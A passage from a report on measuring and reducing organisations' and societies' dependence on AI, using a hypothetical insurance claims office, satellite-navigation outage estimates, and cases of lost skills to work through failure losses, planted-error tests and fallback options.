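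The best worked case comes from investment. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients, each agent reading the news, choosing shares, checking risk and trading. The simulation used real share returns from 1990 to 2022 and assigned agents to AI providers according to measured market shares. Kohli first asked how many independent investors such a crowd amounts to. For a large number of clients the answer is approximately

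1 ÷ [(1 − *h*) × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *H*)].

Here *h* is the part of each agent's view that comes from its client's own circumstances, and *r* is the part of the rest that all providers' models have in common. *H* measures market concentration (the sum of the providers' squared market shares). With one provider at 80.5% of chatbot use, *H* is 0.66. Setting *h* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.48 gives 2.0, so the views of millions of clients vary about as much as those of two people. Even with countless small providers, the figure would reach only 3.5, because the models resemble one another.

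Kohli then gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% at 40% and 0.19% at 10%. The damage from one provider's fault therefore grows with its share of agents, though somewhat less than proportionally. When every provider had the same fault, the number of providers made no difference.

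The worst market-wide selling came instead from automatic rules that made agents sell when prices became volatile or a client's losses passed a limit. Disagreements between models mostly move money from one share to another, but a common rule makes everyone sell at once. Varying the rules, spreading sales over several days and capping the agents' share of trading cut the most extreme falls by 63%, while spreading clients across more providers made almost no difference. Something similar happened in real markets in October 1987, when institutions managing $60–90 billion by formula sold into a falling market.

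This is one researcher's simulation, and its results depend on assumptions about how sales move prices. It still gives an assessor good reason to ask whether the users share a model, a data source or a rule. If several insurers automatically pay any amount under £1,000 that their tool proposes, that rule lets a pricing fault through at all of them. Buying from different AI providers would help only if the fault lay in one provider's model.

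### Distrusting a system that works

Trusting a reliable AI too little also does harm. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to an AI for diagnosing written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the AI and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. The AI alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so on these written cases the doctors gained almost nothing from an AI that did better than they did.

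After a scare, a whole office could refuse to use a sound tool. Going by the test week, each week that the claims staff did so would delay about 100 customers. The office needs people who trust the AI in proportion to how often it is right, but this is hard to teach with a tool that staff rarely see fail.

Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026), in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, deliberately gave students on a visual analytics course a weaker model, which ran on their own computers and made mistakes often enough for them to notice. One group had to think through each task before consulting the model, another had to evaluate its output against course materials, and a third could use it freely. Forty-two students completed all three surveys. The final average credibility scores, adjusted for starting scores, were 5.65 in the group that thought first, 6.22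 in the group that had to check the output and 6.60 in the unrestricted group. Only the difference between the group that thought first and the unrestricted group was statistically significant.

The unrestricted group's trust rose during the course even though the model visibly made mistakes, so seeing errors is not enough to lower trust. But lower trust does not necessarily mean better judgement, and Islam and colleagues did not measure whether students caught more errors or rejected more good answers. Every group used the weak model, so the exercise can't show whether a weak model teaches more than a strong one. An office could easily copy the order of work by having assessors write down a rough figure before they see the tool's.

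### Running a planted-error test

The office can plant errors to find out how many its staff would catch. Closed claims are again the safest material, this time disguised as new ones and with no link to the payment system. Every week for eight weeks, a manager outside the test could add 20 of them to the queue, ten with the tool's correct figure and ten with a wrong one. Wrong figures would then make up about 4% of what staff see. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, a rate that would put any office on its guard.

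The manager keeps the only list of planted claims and removes each one once somebody has approved or corrected it. As with the test week, staff should know that tests happen but not when. The office shouldn't use the results to discipline anyone, or people will start rejecting everything. If a planted figure reaches a real customer, the test stops. Afterwards everyone should see which figures were wrong, because an assessor who accepted a false ceiling price might otherwise reuse it. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also learned whom to trust only when they saw the right answers.

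The office should record how many wrong figures staff accept and how many right ones they reject. Whoever marks the results shouldn't know which claims had planted errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025) included the same precaution in the design of its trial with doctors. If staff catch 20 of the 80 wrong figures, the catch rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 36%.

That rate doesn't measure how far the tool misled people, because some would have made the same mistake alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out two ways to account for this. One is to count only cases in which the person first gave a different answer, which the office can do if assessors write down their own figure before seeing the AI's. The other is to compare people who used the AI with a group that had none. Suppose assessors get 75% of claims wrong with the planted errors, and would have got 20%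 of the same claims wrong without the AI. The tool then misled them on (75 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 69%, of the claims they would have got right alone.

Half of the planted errors should be the same mistake, such as ceilings priced a fifth too low, so that the office can see how long it takes someone to report a pattern instead of just correcting a claim. The office should measure this in examples rather than days. If someone reports the pattern after 20 wrong ceilings, that takes four weeks in the test, but it would take about one week if a real fault affected 20 payments a week.

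### When to stop using the tool

A poor result shows that people would miss a fault, not that the tool has one. The office should first compare the result with its limit for wrong answers. If it will accept at most 40 wrong payments from a single fault, and the example fault sends out three a day, somebody has to notice within 13 working days. If the test suggests that noticing would take 30 working days, the office should stop using the tool for unchecked payments until it can notice faults sooner. Nobody can check fraud scores, so the office would have to test whether the system still flags known frauds from its files.

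Once a real fault comes to light, the office should suspend the tool briefly while it finds out how bad the fault is. The four assessors could recheck 100 recent payments in under two days, starting with those for which the repair bill has arrived. On accuracy alone, stopping altogether makes sense if

error rate × share that gets past staff > accuracy with a sound tool − accuracy without it.

The claims office gets 90 payments in every 100 right with the tool working properly and 79 without it, so the right-hand side is 11 points. If staff miss three quarters of the errors, the fault has to cause errors in about 15 payments in every 100 before the office would be more accurate without the tool. The fault in the example causes eight, which leaves 84 payments right. If the fault affects only ceilings, the office can price ceilings by hand and keep the tool for everything else. It should stop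 using the tool sooner if the errors are large or repeatedly affect the same customers.

The threshold also depends on how well people can still do the work. If the assessors' unaided accuracy falls to 70%, the fault would have to spoil about 27 payments in 100 before they did better without the tool. The more skill people lose, the worse the tool can get before it makes sense to switch it off.

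## Estimate the loss for an organisation and a society

The claims office can now combine its map, its test week and its skill checks to estimate its exposure. It counts correct payments, because speed alone would understate the loss. With the AI, it settles 250 claims a week and gets 90% right, which makes 225 correct payments. Before the AI, it settled 200 and got 80% right, which makes 160. If output with the AI is 100, the pre-AI baseline is therefore about 70.

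### The claims office's exposure

Suppose the office loses the AI for six months. The table shows the pace staff could sustain over that time doing each step by hand. Nobody in the office has ever done the fraud checks, so the 20% is based on a crude version, such as phoning the builder and searching for old claims from the same address.

| Step | Share of staff time with the AI | Speed without it | Time per claim without it |
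|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 0.4 | 40% | 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1.00 |
| Assessment | 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.50 |
| Letters | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 |
| Fraud checks | 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.50 |
| Whole claim | 1.0 | | 2.25 |

The office keeps less of its output than the 52% found by weighting each step's speed by its share of staff time (0.16 + 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.52). Every claim needs all four steps, and people spend longer on the slow ones. For the same reason, a driver who covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour and the other half at 60 averages 40, not 45.

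A claim that used to take one unit of staff time now takes 2.25, so the office produces 1 ÷ 2.25, or 44%, of its usual output. That is about 100 correct payments a week. In general,

output = 1 ÷ (sum over all steps of share of time ÷ speed).

This assumes that staff can move to wherever the work piles up. If everyone stays at their own step, the slowest step limits the output. The office then produces 20%, or 45 correct payments a week, while the people who write letters have little to do.

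Even 44% would stretch the assessors. It needs the equivalent of 4.4 full-time people on assessment, and only four can do that work, so they would have to work about 11% longer than usual. The test week looked better, with 150 claims settled instead of the usual 250, but staff did no fraud checks that week. At these speeds, the four assessors would also have had to work 50% longer than usual, which people can do for a week but not for six months.

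Managers might drop the fraud checks. Each claim would then take 1.75 units, and output would rise to 57%. The office would seem to be doing better, but some of its loss would now be payments on fraudulent claims.

Without that shortcut, output falls 56 points, from 100 to 44. The first 30 points are the loss of the earlier gain, and the other 26 are a fall below the baseline of 70. Those 26 points come partly from faded skill and partly from decisions unrelated to skill, such as not replacing the investigator.

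### How recovery changes the total

The 56 points describe the start of the failure. Staff would probably relearn some of the work and find better ways to share it. Suppose the office moves back towards its baseline of 70, and half of the remaining gap closes every *h* weeks. The shortfall after *t* weeks is then 30 + 26 × 2^(−*t*/*h*), and over *T* weeks it adds up to

30*T* + 26 × (*h* ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)).

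Over six months (26 weeks), the office would lose the following, in weeks of normal output:

| Recovery towards the baseline | Lost gain | Fall below baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Half the gap every 4 weeks | 7.8 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| Half the gap every 13 weeks | 7.8 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| None | 7.8 | 6.8 | 14.6 |

Multiplying the initial loss by the length of the failure gives 14.6 weeks, which is more than 50% too high if recovery is quick. For a one-week failure, the same calculation is almost exactly right.

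The table also counts all missed work as permanently lost, although some of it may only be late. After the test week, staff worked about 12% faster than normal to catch up. At that pace they could make up for a one-week failure in under five weeks, but 9.3 weeks of lost output would take about a year and a half, and many customers would have given up or gone to court by then.

Recovery may also go backwards if one of the four assessors resigns under the strain. The other three can handle only 30% of the usual claims in normal hours, and a replacement needs a year of training.

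Some organisations multiply the loss from each kind of failure by its yearly probability and add up the results, which can hide the failure that matters most. If a six-month withdrawal has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the average loss is about half a working day a year. Ordinary outages that take the AI away for 0.6% of working time lose almost a whole day before staff catch up on any of the work. The outages have the larger average loss, though customers would hardly notice them and the withdrawal could ruin the office. It is better to report each failure separately and compare it with the limits the organisation has set.

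### From one office to a whole society

A society's loss is more than the sum of separate losses like this one, because offices that lose their AI together compete for the same few experts. An insurer that loses its AI alone might close half of its gap every four weeks, with help from a competitor's assessors. Suppose fifty insurers lose their AI on the same day, and each therefore closes half of its gap only every 13 weeks. Together they would lose 575 weeks of output instead of 465. They may also not know whom to ask, because each office's directories don't cover retired staff of other firms.

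Organisations also depend on one another. A builder waits for the insurer's payment before starting a repair, and the insurer waits for the builder's quote before settling the claim. Suppose the loss of AI directly costs insurers 30% of their output and builders 10%. Suppose also that every 10 points builders lose cost insurers another 4, and every 10 points insurers lose cost builders another 5. Then

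insurers' loss = 0.30 + 0.4 × builders' loss
builders' loss = 0.10 + 0.5 × insurers' loss.

Solving the two together gives a loss of 42.5% for insurers and about 31% for builders. If the two industries are the same size, their average loss rises from 20% to 37%. Economists make the same calculation for whole countries, using tables of what each industry buys from the others. The method assumes fixed proportions, so it overstates the losses from short failures, when firms can use their stocks, and ignores the substitutes that people find in long ones.

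Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, analyse how an AI failure might spread through a civilisation and distinguish common-mode failure from a failure that passes from one service to the next. Several services failing together doesn't show that one caused another to fail. An assessor needs to know which happened, because a new supplier for the builders' software wouldn't help a builder who is waiting for an insurer's money.

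The average total loss is the sum of the average losses, even if the failures tend to happen together. That tendency does raise the chance of many severe losses at the same time. The sum is too low if one failure makes another worse and the losses were measured separately. It is too high if the assessor counts the same harm twice, for example as a late payment by the insurer and a lost sale for the builder.

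Repair may itself need AI. If the engineers installing a replacement system also work at 44% of their usual speed, a ten-week job takes them about 23 weeks. Wu found that blockchain operators released fewer new trading programs during outages, which suggests that software work is exposed in this way. Electricity grids have the same problem. Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators keep some that can start on their own.

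Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as feedback, in which a communications failure slows the emergency response and the slow response prolongs the failure. They add that responses can dampen a disruption, so it will not necessarily grow. Governments can also suspend minor rules and move staff to the services that matter most.

### What losing satellite navigation would cost

The closest official estimates are for satellite navigation, another service that millions of people use without thinking about who supplies it. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023) and their colleagues at a consultancy made the British estimate for the UK Space Agency, in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*. GNSS stands for global navigation satellite systems, which are the American GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts. In the main scenario, all four fail for a typical week of 2019 and then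 return to full service.

For each sector of the economy, they asked how people use the signals, what the signals are worth in a normal year, which backups exist and what a week without the signals would cost. The results below are in millions of pounds.

| Sector | Benefit in a year | Loss in a seven-day failure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 5,805 | 3,534 |
| Road | 5,674 | 1,660 |
| Maritime | 568 | 1,500 |
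| Agriculture | 524 | 224 |
| Aviation | 188 | 4 |
| Surveying | 128 | 527 |
| Rail | 20 | 140 |
| Finance | 2 | 0 |
| All sectors, including others | 13,622 | 7,644 |

A week without the signals would cost more than half of a year's benefit, and in surveying it would cost four times the annual benefit. The losses can be this large because the two columns use different comparisons. Flytkjær and Sabri measured the benefit against the best possible alternative, which is what Britain might have built if satellite navigation had never existed. They measured the loss against the best alternative available on the day. The same difference appears in the claims office, which would still have its investigator and produce 70 if the AI had never come, but produces 44 after having the AI and losing it.

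A sector's use of a technology is a poor guide to how much it would lose if the technology failed. Automatic cranes at ports need satellite signals and have no fallback, so a week's failure would cost port operations about £1.3 billion, although the researchers put no figure on the benefit of the signals to ports. Stock exchanges would lose nothing, because their clocks keep accurate time long after the signal is lost.

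The researchers estimate that a 24-hour failure would cost £1,424 million. At that rate, a week would cost almost £10 billion, but their estimate for a week is about £2.3 billion lower, presumably because people find ways round the problem.

An earlier version of the study, from 2017, estimated the loss from a five-day failure at about £5.2 billion. Lengthening the failure to seven days added £2.1 billion. Growth in use added £1,174 million, and better backups removed £1,171 million. On the roads, the annual benefit rose by 71% while the estimated loss fell by 14%, because many drivers had switched to phones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts. This is good evidence that a society can use a technology more without becoming more exposed to its failure.

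The figures have weaknesses that any AI estimate would share. The researchers interviewed more than 20 people in the affected industries and took their answers at face value, and they warn that some interviewees may have been complacent or unwilling to admit a weakness. They also assumed that backups would work as planned and that nothing else would fail, though a solar storm strong enough to disable the satellites might also cut off electricity.

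The American estimate came from the research institute RTI International in 2019. According to GPS World's *What value does precise timing hold for GPS?*, the institute studied ten industries and, at the request of a government committee, added an estimate for a 30-day GPS failure, assuming that other countries' systems would also be disrupted. The loss came to about $1 billion a day. ExecutiveGov's *US Would See $1B in Economic Losses During GPS Outage* (2019) adds that it would be 50% higher in the planting season of April and May, when farmers rely on the signals most, so an estimate for a typical week can understate the loss from a failure at a critical time. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* says the effects would depend partly on how quickly industries could go back to older technology.

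Both estimates come to roughly a billion a day, but the American economy is about seven times the size of the British one. Relative to the size of the economy, the British figure is about ten times higher. Nearly half of it comes from the emergency services, which are not among the ten American industries. The American estimate also covers a month rather than a week, which gives people more time to adapt. Even without the emergency services, the British figure would be more than five times higher. Two careful studies of the same mature technology differ this much, so a first estimate for AI could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

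In *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, Mason, Bonomo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation looked at realistic threats to GPS and found that the costs were "surprisingly low" once they counted existing alternatives and the ways people would adapt. They advised the US government against building a system mainly as a backup. The US Department of Homeland Security drew on this work to recommend that users deal with temporary failures themselves, by using local backups or postponing work. RTI International, by contrast, found that a loss of $1 billion a day far outweighed the cost of building a backup.

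Much of this disagreement comes from the failure each team assumed. RTI International assumed a total loss lasting a month, whereas the RAND researchers asked which failures were realistic. There is also a reason not to leave protection entirely to users. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that organisations that use satellite timing have too little incentive to protect it, because much of the cost of a failure falls on others. An insurer has the same problem, since the customer with the leaking roof bears much of the cost of a late payment.

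### What an estimate for AI would need

A national estimate for AI could follow the same steps, with these inputs:

1. a stated failure: which models stop, for whom, for how long, and whether people can still use models that run on their own computers
2. the tasks AI does in each sector, and the share of the work they make up
3. tested unaided performance on those tasks
4. the stock of finished work and the fallbacks each sector could use, including how many people could use them at once
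5. the dependence of sectors on one another
6. a separate estimate for silent failure.

We can learn something about the second of these from surveys of how many people use AI, but almost nothing about the third. The satellite researchers could rely on interviews partly because satellite navigation has a few well-defined uses and engineers know how long a backup clock keeps time. Few managers know how long their staff could work without AI, and Ward's experiments with search engines suggest that the staff may not know either. Planned withdrawals of AI in a sample of hospitals, insurers, councils and software firms would provide better figures. These tests need not cover the whole economy, because three sectors accounted for 88% of the loss in the British estimate.

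Satellite navigation also shows why silent failure needs its own estimate. On 1 April 2014 the Russian satellites began to broadcast false positions. Receivers in Asia that could also use the American and Chinese systems discarded the Russian data, which disagreed with the other two. In Europe many receivers had only the American and Russian systems to compare and had no way to determine which was right. Some switched between the two positions, and others reported the average. An office that compares the answers of two AI models could also be unable to tell which is right.

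Any such estimate would go out of date quickly. Flytkjær and Sabri warn that their own results may soon be outdated, and AI tools change much faster than satellites do.

As a rough estimate, suppose that a tenth of a country's work runs like the claims office. If all of that work lost its AI, the country's output would fall by 5.6% at first, of which 3 points would be the loss of the gain from AI and 2.6 points a fall below the baseline. If sectors reduced one another's output, as the insurers and builders did, the total loss would be about 10%.

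### Scoring a society's preparedness

Another approach is to score how well a society could cope, without estimating the loss. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method from the study of natural disasters. It divides what it measures into three parts and uses existing figures as indicators of each. The paper tries the framework on Australia, covering the use of AI in cyber, chemical and biological attacks. The last column shows what to add to cover the loss of AI itself.

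| Part | What it covers | Example from Australia | What the loss of AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | 97.1% of people use the internet | Share of essential work that stops without AI |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding straight after a shock | 1.8 million developers on GitHub, as a stand-in for security experts | People who have done the work unaided in the past year |
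| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce the risk | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | Training that still teaches the work without AI |

The researchers did not give Australia an overall score. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable figures for other countries, so they could not say whether the results were good enough. Some of the data were out of date, and some were missing. One entry, a grade of B− for the country's plan for chemical and biological emergencies, came from Claude, so the assessment itself relied partly on AI. The researchers leave over-reliance on AI, loss of skill and AI failures in financial markets to later work.

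If the framework were used to estimate the loss of AI, some of its indicators would raise a country's score when they should lower it. A country scores higher for using AI to predict cyber threats and monitor disease. These uses help against an attacker, but the country would lose them along with the AI. Counting developers on GitHub has a similar flaw, because it includes people who can no longer write a program without help.

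In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to assess what companies that supply AI agents contribute to society's ability to cope. They chose 16 indicators, four for vulnerability, four for coping and eight for adaptation. The indicators include how widely a company's agents are used, how quickly people can halt them, whether the company reports incidents and whether it repairs the harm its agents cause. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 passages under the indicators.

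Microsoft's documents covered the indicators best where safety and product strategy aligned, as in security products and checks on an agent's identity. Coverage was weakest where a firm promise could cost the company money, as with emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and public reports of incidents. Simons and colleagues assessed what Microsoft publishes, not what it does, and they note that one company can't represent an industry.

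None of the framework's indicators measures what customers could do if the agents stopped. The nearest one measures how widely customers use the agents, which indicates how many people would notice if they stopped. The framework gives credit for letting customers halt a misbehaving agent at once, but someone then has to take over its work. The framework would be more useful if it also measured how much notice a company gives before withdrawing a model and whether customers can take their records with them.

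### How long lost skills take to come back

Cases of lost technical knowledge give some idea of how slow recovery can be. The best-known case involves Fogbank, a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around 1989, then needed more when it decided to refurbish the warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for the US Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year.

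Better records might not have been enough. According to an account that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in the same year, the new factory cleaned one ingredient more thoroughly than the old factory had, which removed an impurity that the material needed. The original makers could not have recorded this need because they never knew about it.

Britain had a related problem with the Astute class of submarines, which it ordered in 1997 after a long gap in design work. The first boat entered service about five years late, partly because skills had been lost during the gap, and the builder brought in experienced engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine yard. The US Naval Academy recovered a skill more easily. It stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellites made this seem unnecessary, and brought the lessons back in 2015. Other navigators still used the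 method, so the academy didn't have to rediscover it.

These cases suggest that how many people still know a skill matters less than whether anyone does. Suppose a country needs 1,000 people who can do some task by hand, and everyone who knows how can train two others a year. The number of experts then triples every year.

| Experts left | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 3.2 |
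| 3 | 5.3 |
| None | Until someone works it out again |

This is optimistic, because people who are teaching can't do much of the work themselves. But it shows why a shrinking number of experts causes little alarm for a long time. If nobody new learns a skill and 5% of those who have it leave their occupation each year, about 600 of every 1,000 remain after ten years and 360 after twenty. Retirement alone would take decades to bring most professions near zero. Job cuts and a loss of skill among people who stay would speed this up.

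The knowledge most at risk is whatever only a few people hold and nobody has written down. If a society lost its knowledge of how one valley floods, for example, no other country could lend an expert to replace it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the harms that AI's spread may cause.

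### How much competence could collapse

People who study dependence on technology give very different answers to how bad a general loss of AI would be.

One answer is that the loss would be modest and brief. People have long relied on tools, and a society that lost its AI would still have what it had a few years ago, when most offices worked without it. Every AI outage so far has ended. The support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied kept much of their speed when their assistant failed, and Hutchins's navigators found a new way to work before they reached harbour. The best evidence at the scale of a country is the RAND findings on GPS and the British estimate in which better backups offset the growth in use. Complete loss is also unlikely, since people can keep running some models on their own computers.

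The other answer is that the loss could be severe, because the conditions that made earlier failures mild are disappearing. Many organisations now depend on the same few providers, so they would lose their AI together and couldn't lend one another staff. The US federal ban on Anthropic showed that an order can cut many organisations off from a provider on the same day. Newcomers who learn with AI may never learn the work itself. Organisations also dismantle the old way of working once it looks redundant, as the planning office did when it cut four posts. Flytkjær and Sabri found a similar problem in navigation, where older methods might no longer be usable because the skills and equipment had decayed. Fogbank shows that money alone does not bring back a lost skill.

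The best evidence on each side is too limited to support its conclusion. The outages that passed lasted hours, and the support agents had worked without the assistant only months before. The RAND researchers found low costs partly because fallbacks existed, and they urged the government to keep them, so their result supports keeping fallbacks. On the other side, Fogbank was a secret material that a handful of people had made for a single customer, whereas millions of people can read a policy or write a letter, and most professions have textbooks. No country has yet lost AI in general, so there is no direct evidence for the severe answer.

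Rough numbers show where the two answers differ. The loss figures come from the claims office, and the rest are invented.

| | Modest | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the country's work that relies on AI | 10% | 30% |
| Loss in that work | 30% (back to the baseline) | 80% (nobody can change jobs) |
| Effect of sectors on one another | None | Nearly doubles the loss |
| Loss of national output | 3% | About 43% |
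| Length | One month | One year |

The severe total is more than 150 times the modest one. Measurements could narrow a difference this large, but arguments about whether people are resilient won't settle it. The loss in each kind of work is the easiest to measure, because any organisation can switch off its AI for a week. How long the loss lasts is the hardest, since it depends on why the AI failed and how many other people are trying to recover.

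For failures of hours or days, the modest answer has much better support. For failures of several months, the answer probably depends on when they happen. Most experienced staff today learned their work before AI, so a country that lost AI could still find teachers. After a generation without training in unaided work, the same failure would do far more damage, even if AI use hadn't grown.

### When a disruption becomes permanent

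A loss of 43% for a year would be a disaster, but most of what it destroyed could come back. Sienicki and Sienicki name three outcomes that would make a catastrophe permanent: human extinction, a collapse after which civilisation can never rebuild enough of its capacity, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future. The size and duration of the damage are not enough to establish any of them. A society that hasn't recovered after fifty years may still be recovering, so anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic route to recovery remains.

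They express part of this as a calculation:

chance of a permanent outcome = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding permanent loss after one) + chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe.

They don't fill in any numbers. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 2%, and that humanity would avoid permanent loss after 95% of such catastrophes. The first part, the chance of a permanent loss, is then 0.1%. Now suppose a new safeguard prevents half of the catastrophes, all of them ones that people would have recovered from. The chance of avoiding permanent loss after a catastrophe drops to 90%, but there are half as many catastrophes and the chance of a permanent loss is still 0.1%. It is therefore a mistake to judge a country's safety only by how well it would recover.

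The loss of a skill is hardly ever permanent by itself. People worked out every skill once, and they eventually worked out Fogbank again. Losing AI would lead to permanent collapse only if something else also happened, such as food or power supplies failing for so long that nobody was left to relearn the work.

A loss of coordination may be the most plausible further cause. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment, experts and knowledge and still be unable to bring them together where people need them. This is a failure of transactive memory on the scale of a country. The engineers who can restart a water plant by hand may still be alive, but that helps little if the only record of who they are is in a system that needs AI to search it.

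The last term of the formula covers a loss of control without any catastrophe. An organisation can keep the legal right to switch off an AI, and physical access to the switch, but be unable to use either because it has no other way to do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, rather than whether they have the right to. A council can check this for its planning office by counting how many applications the planners could decide in a week without the AI. If they could decide almost none, the council's right to switch it off is of little use, even if the AI has never failed.

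## Reduce the exposure and check that it fell

If a council's planners could decide almost no applications without the AI, the council can reduce that dependence by arranging another source of AI, keeping a simpler way of doing the work, or keeping people who can do it unaided. Each remedy helps in only some failures, so the office should start with the failures that would take it past its limits.

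| Remedy | Where it helps | Where it doesn't | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | One provider fails or withdraws | Both fail together or make the same error | Testing every task on both |
| Smaller model on the office's own computers | Any failure outside the building | Power cuts, errors of its own | Equipment, upkeep, weaker answers |
| Simpler software | Every AI model fails | Unusual cases | Keeping its rules up to date |
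| Trained people in post | All failures, including silent ones | More work than they can handle | Salaries and lost speed |
| Written procedures | Long withdrawals | The first hours | Regular revision |
| Regular work without AI | Keeps the trained people ready | Adds no staff | Slower work on those days |

### Other machines

A second provider is the quickest remedy for most office work. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between a firm's systems and the model, so that the firm can change models without rebuilding everything else. The claims office could do this for its letters, but only its software supplier could do it for intake. The office should ask which provider the supplier would switch to and whether the two share a cloud. Even unrelated providers can fail together, as ChatGPT and Claude did in September 2026. Sending some real work through the second provider every week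 also helps, because instructions written for one model may not suit another.

A second model can help people notice a silent failure if the two models give different prices for a repair. It won't help if both use the same outdated price list.

A smaller model on the office's own computers keeps working when an order or a fault cuts off every provider. It also changes only when the office changes it, whereas outside providers can update a model without notice. But it may not help with the step that limits output. Suppose a small model lets staff do intake at 80% of the usual speed instead of 40%, which cuts the time per claim from 2.25 units to 1.75. Output would hardly rise, because the four assessors can price only 40% of the usual claims in normal hours. With two more assessors, the time saved could raise output from 44% to 57%.

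Simpler software suits tasks that people can reduce to rules. A program could flag any second claim from the same address within two years, which would miss clever fraud but would be better than nothing. Shelby suggests the same for payment monitoring. Somebody has to update the rules, or they will miss newer kinds of fraud.

He also recommends running cases with known answers through a model and deciding in advance how many errors should trigger the fallback. Every morning, the claims office could send its payment tool 20 closed claims, including several ceilings. The fault that sent out three wrong payments a day might then show up on the first morning instead of the sixtieth. This works only for the kinds of repair in the sample. The office also needs to know how much the tool's results normally vary, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

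### People and procedures

Trained people can notice when an AI is wrong and take over when it fails, but a good AI gives an organisation less reason to keep them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation that decides how much checking skill to maintain while an automated checker helps its staff. With the weakest checker, the organisation caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. With the best one, it caught 99.3% and then 21.5%, because it had kept up no routine practice. These figures are calculated rather than observed, but the result doesn't depend on carelessness, because the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill.

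A promise to retrain people after the AI fails doesn't solve this. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation loses 10% of its skill each period, and its training takes four periods to have any effect. To have enough skill until then, it must start with about 1.37 times what it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³). The claims office takes a year to train an assessor. If it needs six assessors and expects one in seven to leave each year, it should have seven.

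These people cost more than their salaries, because they work more slowly when they practise without the AI. They can also leave. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) finds, in another model, that a firm whose staff can't leave gives the most practice to its least skilled people, who have the most to gain. If staff can leave, the firm may switch to its most skilled people, because a job that builds skills helps to attract and keep them. The claims office should not make that switch, because its four assessors can already price repairs and it needs more people who can.

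Checkers can catch more errors without extra skill by querying work more readily. In Gan and Gan's illustration, when checkers wrongly query 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%. However, customers with honest claims would wait longer.

Written procedures are cheap and help people relearn a task during a long withdrawal. They fail when nobody updates them, as happened with the planning office's four versions of the rules. They can also make a skill seem better preserved than it is. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Coast Guard policy requires crews of the largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars), but most sextants get more attention during the annual inventory than on watch.

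### Which skills to keep

The case for keeping a skill is strongest where the harm is immediate, relearning is slow and there is no other fallback. An office can usually let a skill go if people could relearn it before the harm reached its limit. For the claims office, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | When customers suffer | Time to relearn | Other fallback | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
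| Typing in claims | Within days | Hours | Small local model | No practice |
| Pricing repairs | Within days | A year | None | Practise, and train two more people |
| Writing letters | Within weeks | Days | Templates, another chatbot | Let it go |
| Spotting fraud | Over months | More than a year | Simple rules | Pay the retired investigator to train one person |

Keeping most old skills alive wastes effort. If all 20 claims staff worked without AI one day in ten, at 44% of their usual speed, the office would lose 5.6% of its output, or 14 working days a year. Its average loss from outages and a possible six-month withdrawal is less than a day and a half a year, so the practice would lose about ten times as much work as it could save.

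Limiting practice to the four assessors would reduce output much less. They price repairs by hand at 60% of their usual speed, so practising one day in ten would reduce the office's output by about two days a year. This is still slightly more than the average loss, so the case for it depends on the rare failure that would take the office far past its limits, and on the wrong payments that the assessors catch in the meantime.

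Managers may resist practice even when it takes little time. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) followed 42 staff at a hospital group for a year after it introduced an AI that drafts radiotherapy plans. By the ninth month, at least three of the specialists who prepare the plans said they had become slower without it. A physicist called for protected time to plan by hand, and an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But if staff planned by hand one day in ten at their old speed, planning would still be 13.5% faster than before the AI. The evidence of lost skill was informal, mostly staff's own accounts and a workshop exercise with a couple of people.

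### How often to practise

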